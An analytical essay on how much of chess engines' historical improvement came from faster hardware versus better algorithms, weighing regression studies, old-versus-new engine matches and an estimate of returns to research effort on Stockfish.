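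The later ratings also bear on whether open-source engines sped up progress, a question that Grace left open. Many programmers believed they had, by letting everyone share ideas. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini was the strongest in 2013, said that it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from Stockfish and another open-source engine, IPPOLIT. Grace found no sign of faster progress in the ratings. Since then, open-source engines have taken the top places on the rating lists, but the rate of improvement has stayed close to what it was in the early 2000s.

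### Computing power and ratings since 1957

Thompson and colleagues asked how much of the progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration came from computing power. Their chess data extend from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where engines play one another.

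Over the whole period, engines gained an average of 37.6 points a year, and the computing power they used grew by 38 percent a year. The authors measured this computing power in positions per second. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 engines:

rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues note that the Deep Blue team's planning estimate was similar, at 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

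The 88 percent describes how closely the engines follow this line. Ratings in the sample range from novice level to far above any human, and differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variance. The paper attributes the other 12 percent to factors such as algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power. These figures do not show that faster hardware caused 88 percent of the gain.

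### Two trends that rise together

Suppose that hardware doubles in speed every two years, that each doubling is worth 50 points, and that better algorithms add another 25 points a year. After 20 years, engines have gained 500 points from hardware and 500 from algorithms. A researcher who plots their ratings against computing power alone sees 1,000 points over ten doublings. The line fits perfectly, with a slope of 100 points per doubling, and computing power "explains" 100 percent of the variation. The slope is twice its true value because it includes the algorithmic gain:

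fitted slope = 50 + (25 points a year) / (0.5 doublings a year) = 100

The chess record has the same problem. Computing power rose steadily from 1957 to 2019 while programmers kept improving their algorithms, so anything that grew at a steady rate over those years would fit the ratings well. The paper's conclusion is more careful than the 88 percent figure suggests, crediting computing power together with "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

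Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware. On the same computer, an engine searches more positions per second if its programmer writes faster code, and fewer if its evaluation function becomes more elaborate.

Thompson and colleagues use evidence from outside their regression to argue that more computing power causes better results. Engineers in all five fields have run experiments in which it did. Thompson and colleagues concede that this evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, because the computers that engines used have become cheaper since then and programmers may have taken less care to prove that extra power improved play. They also note that the owners of systems in these fields paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them, which would have made little sense if the extra power did not help. Both arguments show that faster computers improve play, which chess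 programmers hardly dispute, but not that a tenfold increase in computing power is worth 242 points when the algorithm stays the same.

The study also includes a test that is less vulnerable to shared trends, comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power instead of comparing their levels. For chess, the estimate fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, or 28 per doubling, and computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. The study notes that this test is demanding, because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. Errors in the computing figures would also pull the estimate toward zero. With a standard error of 55 points, the true value per tenfold increase could be anywhere from about zero to 200, which includes all of Grace's range.

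Thompson and colleagues measured computing power growing by 38 percent a year, which is one doubling about every 2.2 years. At Grace's 30 to 60 points per doubling, that growth accounts for 14 to 28 of the 37.6 points that engines gained each year, or 37 to 74 percent. The two studies' accounts of chess history are therefore much closer than their headline numbers suggest. Most of the difference arises because Thompson and colleagues used a slope fitted to the historical record, which includes algorithmic gains, while Grace's figures are estimates for engines whose software stays the same.

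Separating the effects of computing power and algorithms requires cases in which the two did not rise together, such as Deep Blue and the phone running Pocket Fritz 4. At 126 million positions per second, the fitted line predicts a rating of 3038 for Deep Blue, which is at least 160 points above its performance against Kasparov. For Pocket Fritz 4, it predicts about 2120 at the unconfirmed speed of 20,000 positions per second, or 2390 at the higher estimate of 260,000. Both predictions are well below 2600, a cautious lower limit for the phone's strength. The line's predictions are too high for the older machine and too low for the newer one, as we would expect if algorithms improved a great deal in the twelve years between them.

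## What happens when new engines run on old hardware, and old engines on new?

Historical ratings are hard to interpret because hardware and algorithms changed together. Running an engine on a computer from another era helps separate their effects. In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. An algorithm of the third kind helps only when there is plenty of computation, so it would have been little use to a programmer in the 1990s.

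Christiano proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. In the other, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to win. This result also includes adaptation to bigger computers. If the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old computer's power, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power, software has improved 100-fold at the old scale, and adaptation adds another factor of 100.

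### Stockfish 8 with less and less computation

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, had already run a version of the match on old hardware by slowing down Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that does not use a neural network. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) gives his detailed results. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, which it earned at about 17.5 million positions per move. He then had it play against itself with half the thinking time, and kept halving the time until it was searching about 4,300 positions per move. The table shows some of the steps.

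| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost per halving since the row above | Deep Blue's 23 billion positions, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | | 1,300 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 | 21,000 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 76 | 168,000 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 | 337,000 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 225 | 5 million |

Each doubling adds much less strength as the engine gets stronger. The gains measured for single doublings are noisy, because hippke played only 100 games for some of them, but the trend is far larger than the noise. The decline starts at different points for different engines. According to hippke, Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained 70 points per doubling at up to 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points at about 1 million.

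By interpolation, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 at about 83,000 positions per move. This figure could be too high or too low. Matches between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate rating gaps, which would make the slowed-down versions stronger than the table shows. But the starting rating comes from an engine list, which is only loosely tied to the human scale. In 2020, Stockfish's developers made a more cautious estimate that Stockfish 11, on a modern four-core PC, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion takes three minutes a move and the PC searches about 7.8 million positions per second, Stockfish would search 1.4 million positions per move, which is 17 times hippke's figure and 1/16,000 of Deep Blue's.

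The work needed to search one position varies between engines. Stockfish 8 took about 3,100 processor cycles per position on a 2.4-gigahertz Athlon 64, while Hsu estimated up to 40,000 instructions for Deep Blue. On a 75-megahertz Pentium, Stockfish took about 12,000 cycles, partly because it stores the board in 64-bit numbers, which older processors must handle in pieces. Programmers also differ in which positions they count.

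Instructions per second are a better basis for comparison. In his first post, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level with 68 million instructions per second, under the time limits of the 1997 match. Deep Blue ran the equivalent of 1.3 to 5 trillion instructions per second, 19,000 to 74,000 times as many.

### Which PC could have beaten Kasparov?

That first post concluded that a 100-megahertz 486, a PC processor from 1994, would have been enough. The second post gives 1997 instead. The answer depends heavily on how long the engine may think. The table compares the speed needed at three different times per move (83,000 positions divided by the time) with speeds that hippke collected for Stockfish 8 on real PCs.

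| Time per move | Positions per second needed | PCs on either side of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 460 | Already within reach of a 1989 386 (1,000) |
| 22.5 seconds | 3,700 | 1989 386 (1,000) and 1995 Pentium (6,200) |
| 1 second | 83,000 | 1995 Pentium (6,200) and 1999 Pentium III (127,000) |

At the 22.5 seconds per move that CCRL's games allow on average, a PC from the early 1990s would reach champion level. With Deep Blue's three minutes per move, a PC from 1989 would be enough. The 1997 date fits only if the engine has about one second per move, so hippke may have compared the number of positions searched per move with the number computers could search per second.

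A separate test supports the 1989 date, implausible as it sounds. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, Roman Zhukov (2020) matched an April 2020 version of Stockfish against Fruit 2.1, one of the best engines of 2005, on the same processor. Stockfish had eight seconds for a game plus 0.04 seconds per move, while Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move. With a thousandth of Fruit's time, Stockfish was in effect running on a computer that searched 1,340 positions per second, close to the speed of the 386. Stockfish won easily, according to a participant in *The future of computer chess* (2025), a TalkChess thread. SSDF rated a slightly later version of Fruit at 2829 on a much slower PC.

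Neither test reproduces a real 386, which would have had only a few megabytes of memory. In his first post, hippke kept the memory constant, although he later found that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. His rougher estimate of 1994 is therefore safer than 1989. Either way, a PC sold before the 1997 match could probably have beaten Kasparov with software from 2016.

Better software helps less when an engine can do very little computation, because an engine that hardly searches will miss simple tactics, however good its evaluation function is. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020), one user limited a neural-network version of Stockfish to a single ply, or about 4,000 positions per move. It lost all eight games to Mephisto Gideon Professional, an engine from 1993, which searched 15 million positions per move on a modern PC. The limit was harsh, since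 Stockfish could have used 4,000 positions to look several plies ahead along the most important lines, but the result agrees with the bottom row of hippke's ratings.

Neural-network engines are also adapted to bigger computers. Leela, which normally runs on a graphics card, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium. hippke found that Leela lost strength faster than Stockfish as the computer got slower.

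### Old engines on modern computers

Testing an old engine on new hardware is harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke wanted to use a 1990s version of Fritz but could not connect it to modern testing software. He instead used Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, which lost all 1,000 fast games it played against a current Stockfish on a modern computer.

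Rebel's score of zero sets only a lower limit on the rating gap, because the Elo formula cannot convert a zero score into a number. If Rebel had drawn even three games in a thousand on average, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing no draws. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 points, so the true gap was probably at least that large. Measuring it properly would take far more games, or a much faster computer for Rebel.

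Rating lists are a partial substitute, because they sometimes include the same engine on two computers. In SSDF's December 2014 list, reproduced in Constance's thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, Rebel 6 is rated 109 points higher on a 90-megahertz Pentium than on a 486. Deep Fritz 8 gained 116 points from SSDF's 2008 hardware upgrade, close to the average for all engines. But SSDF did not run any of these engines on computers much newer than the engines themselves.

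The match is possible when the engines are closer in age. hippke had Stockfish 3, from 2013, play Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed 32 times as much computation to draw level, so the software improvements were equivalent to five doublings of hardware speed. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor rose about eightfold, or three doublings, from 10 to 78 million positions per second.

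Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379 points that separate the two versions on CCRL's list, or 30 percent of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers measured in games between versions. hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress. That overstates its share, because both gaps were measured on equal hardware and so reflect software alone. The total progress is the software gain plus the hardware gain:

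hardware's share, using CCRL's gap: 189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33 percent

hardware's share, using the developers' gap: 189 / (189 + 631) ≈ 23 percent

These figures are rough. Every game lasted 30 seconds or less, and a doubling usually gains more in fast games than in slow ones. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the first three doublings gained 189 points, the last two must have gained at least another 190 to close the gap, although each doubling should gain less than the one before. The 32-fold figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a rating scale.

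An estimate for a longer period gives software a larger share. Uski (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, quotes a Stockfish developer known as Vondele, who compared Stockfish 2 on a top processor of about 2010 with Stockfish 14.1 on a top processor of 2022. He estimated that the older combination would need more than 4,000 times as long to produce analysis of similar strength, and attributed a factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware. The software figure includes the gain from neural networks, but the quotation doesn't show how he arrived at that figure.

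In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tested two strong players' claim that engines had improved over the past decade only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8, then one of the two best engines, on a 2013 LG phone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core Intel i7 desktop. The desktop was about 50 times as fast, judging by how long Komodo took to search 20 plies on each device. The phone won four games and drew two.

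By the Elo formula, a score of 5–1 puts the phone 280 points ahead. The desktop was 50 times faster, which is 5.6 doublings in speed. At 40 to 60 points per doubling, that should have given it an advantage of 225 to 340 points. Komodo's software was therefore about 500 to 620 points better, close to the 507 points that separated Komodo 8 from Shredder 9 on a single core in CCRL's list at the time. Six games are too few to establish the size of the lead, and an engine written in 2006 may not have made full use of a newer processor. But faster hardware can't explain the phone's win, because the phone was much slower.

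### Why the level of play changes the answer

hippke later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 computer world championship. Christiano concluded from the results that modern algorithms would have let a team win that event with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation. Modern hardware would have reduced the spending by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware was much more important.

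By contrast, software deserves almost all the credit for reaching the strength of 2015 engines. The old algorithms gain so little from extra computation that no practical computer would bring them to that level.

The same two engines can support both conclusions. Suppose the old engine gains 40 points each time its computation doubles, the new one gains 60, and the old engine needs 32 times as much computation as the new one to reach 2400. To get from 2400 to 3000, the old engine needs 15 more doublings and the new one needs 10. At 3000, the old engine therefore needs 32 × 2⁵ = 1,024 times as much computation, so the saving from better software has grown 32-fold without any change to either program.

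Image recognition has the same problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that estimates of how fast algorithms improve can vary about tenfold, depending on the target accuracy researchers choose. Software appears to matter more relative to hardware when the target is hard, because an old algorithm can reach an easy target with more computation.

The saving also depends on which old engine is used for comparison. Christiano noted that it would be far larger than 50-fold if the comparison were with Deep Blue, which lacked much of the pruning that PC engines used.

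Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, ran the largest test supporting the view that most of the improvement came from hardware. *Final results* (Hyatt, 2010) compared Crafty's 1995 and 2010 versions on the same computer, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version was 360 points stronger. To measure the value of hardware, Hyatt reduced the 1995 version's thinking time. Its strength fell by 76 points at half its normal time and by another 88 at a quarter.

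Crafty searched 20,000 positions per second on a 1995 Pentium. On a six-core processor in 2010, the same version searched 30 million, though Hyatt counted this as 22.5 million because parallel searches waste some of their work. That is about 1,100 times faster, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, hardware added 800 points, more than two thirds of the total.

Two adjustments reduce hardware's share. Crafty was competitive with the best engines in the mid-1990s, but Hyatt estimated that it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka by 2010. Adding that difference raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 points, or 41 to 45 percent of the total. Hyatt also measured the value of a doubling in speed by slowing the engine down, then applied that value to ten doublings that made it faster, each of which should add less. If each added 50 points on average, hardware would have added 500 points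 and software would account for slightly more than half of the total. Hyatt did not trust either of his totals, but he expected the ratio between them to hold.

Tom Adamczewski reached a result similar to Hyatt's in 2022. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he examined how engines improved at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software in the history of chess.

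### The computation behind better algorithms

All these tests count the computation an engine uses during a game, but not the computation its developers used to improve it. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computation than the old programmers could have used. He chose Stockfish 8 for the comparison with Fritz because later versions contain a trained neural network.

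Even without its network, Stockfish depends on computation done during development, because its developers need tens of thousands of test games to confirm a small improvement. At 30 seconds per game, 40,000 games take one processor core about two weeks. Zhukov's processor searched 1.34 million positions per second on one core, 216 times as many as the 1995 Pentium. The Pentium would have needed more than eight years to play the same games with the same amount of search. Programmers in 1995 might have thought of many of the same ideas, but they could not have found out which ones added two rating points.

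This makes it harder to say what counts as software progress. In the thread *The future of computer chess*, the programmer Christopher Whittington argued that large memories and fast processors had made most of the improvements possible. A poster called syzygy replied that versions of Stockfish without a neural network would run well on a 2005 PC and easily beat the engines of that time. He agreed that hardware had helped in another way, through the internet and the ability to test changes in many fast games. Thorsten Czub later asked whether a network that owes its strength to graphics processors should count as software or hardware progress. Both sides have a point, because a 2005 PC could have run the better program, but programmers could not have afforded to develop it then.

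Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure how much improvement the testing produces. They tracked Stockfish's efficiency, meaning how little computation it needed for the same strength, from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers. Efficiency rose by 55 percent a year, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, while the number of daily tests grew by 23 percent a year.

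They fitted these data to a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A higher λ means extra tests speed up progress more, and a higher β means improvements become harder to find as the engine gets better. The best estimate of the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each time Stockfish's efficiency doubles, its developers need about 2.3 times as many tests to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

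Dividing the two growth rates would have given r = 2.4. That shortcut works only when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for long enough to reach a fixed relationship, which was not true of Stockfish.

The estimate also depends on how many rating points each doubling of computation adds. Erdil and colleagues converted rating gains into efficiency using a formula in which each doubling adds 99 points. If a doubling added only 50 points, the same rating gain would represent about twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r would roughly double to 1.6. For any value below about 82 points, r would exceed 1. The 99-point figure is reasonable for Stockfish's own fast games, where rating gaps and the gain from a doubling are both large, but it is much higher than the 24 points per doubling that hippke found at the top of his scale.

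Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that more tests speed up progress, but there are other reasons for caution. The count of tests leaves out the computation used to train the neural networks, although those networks caused the largest jump in efficiency. Volunteers may also lend more computing time when progress looks promising, so progress may increase the number of tests as well as result from them. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

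They were interested in r because AI systems might take over improving their own software. With a fixed amount of computing power, progress would then accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, the research group where all three worked, treats the chess result as weak evidence against acceleration. It adds that software may have improved as quickly as it did partly because faster hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. The Stockfish result cannot settle whether this is true, because its volunteers' computers kept getting faster throughout the period.
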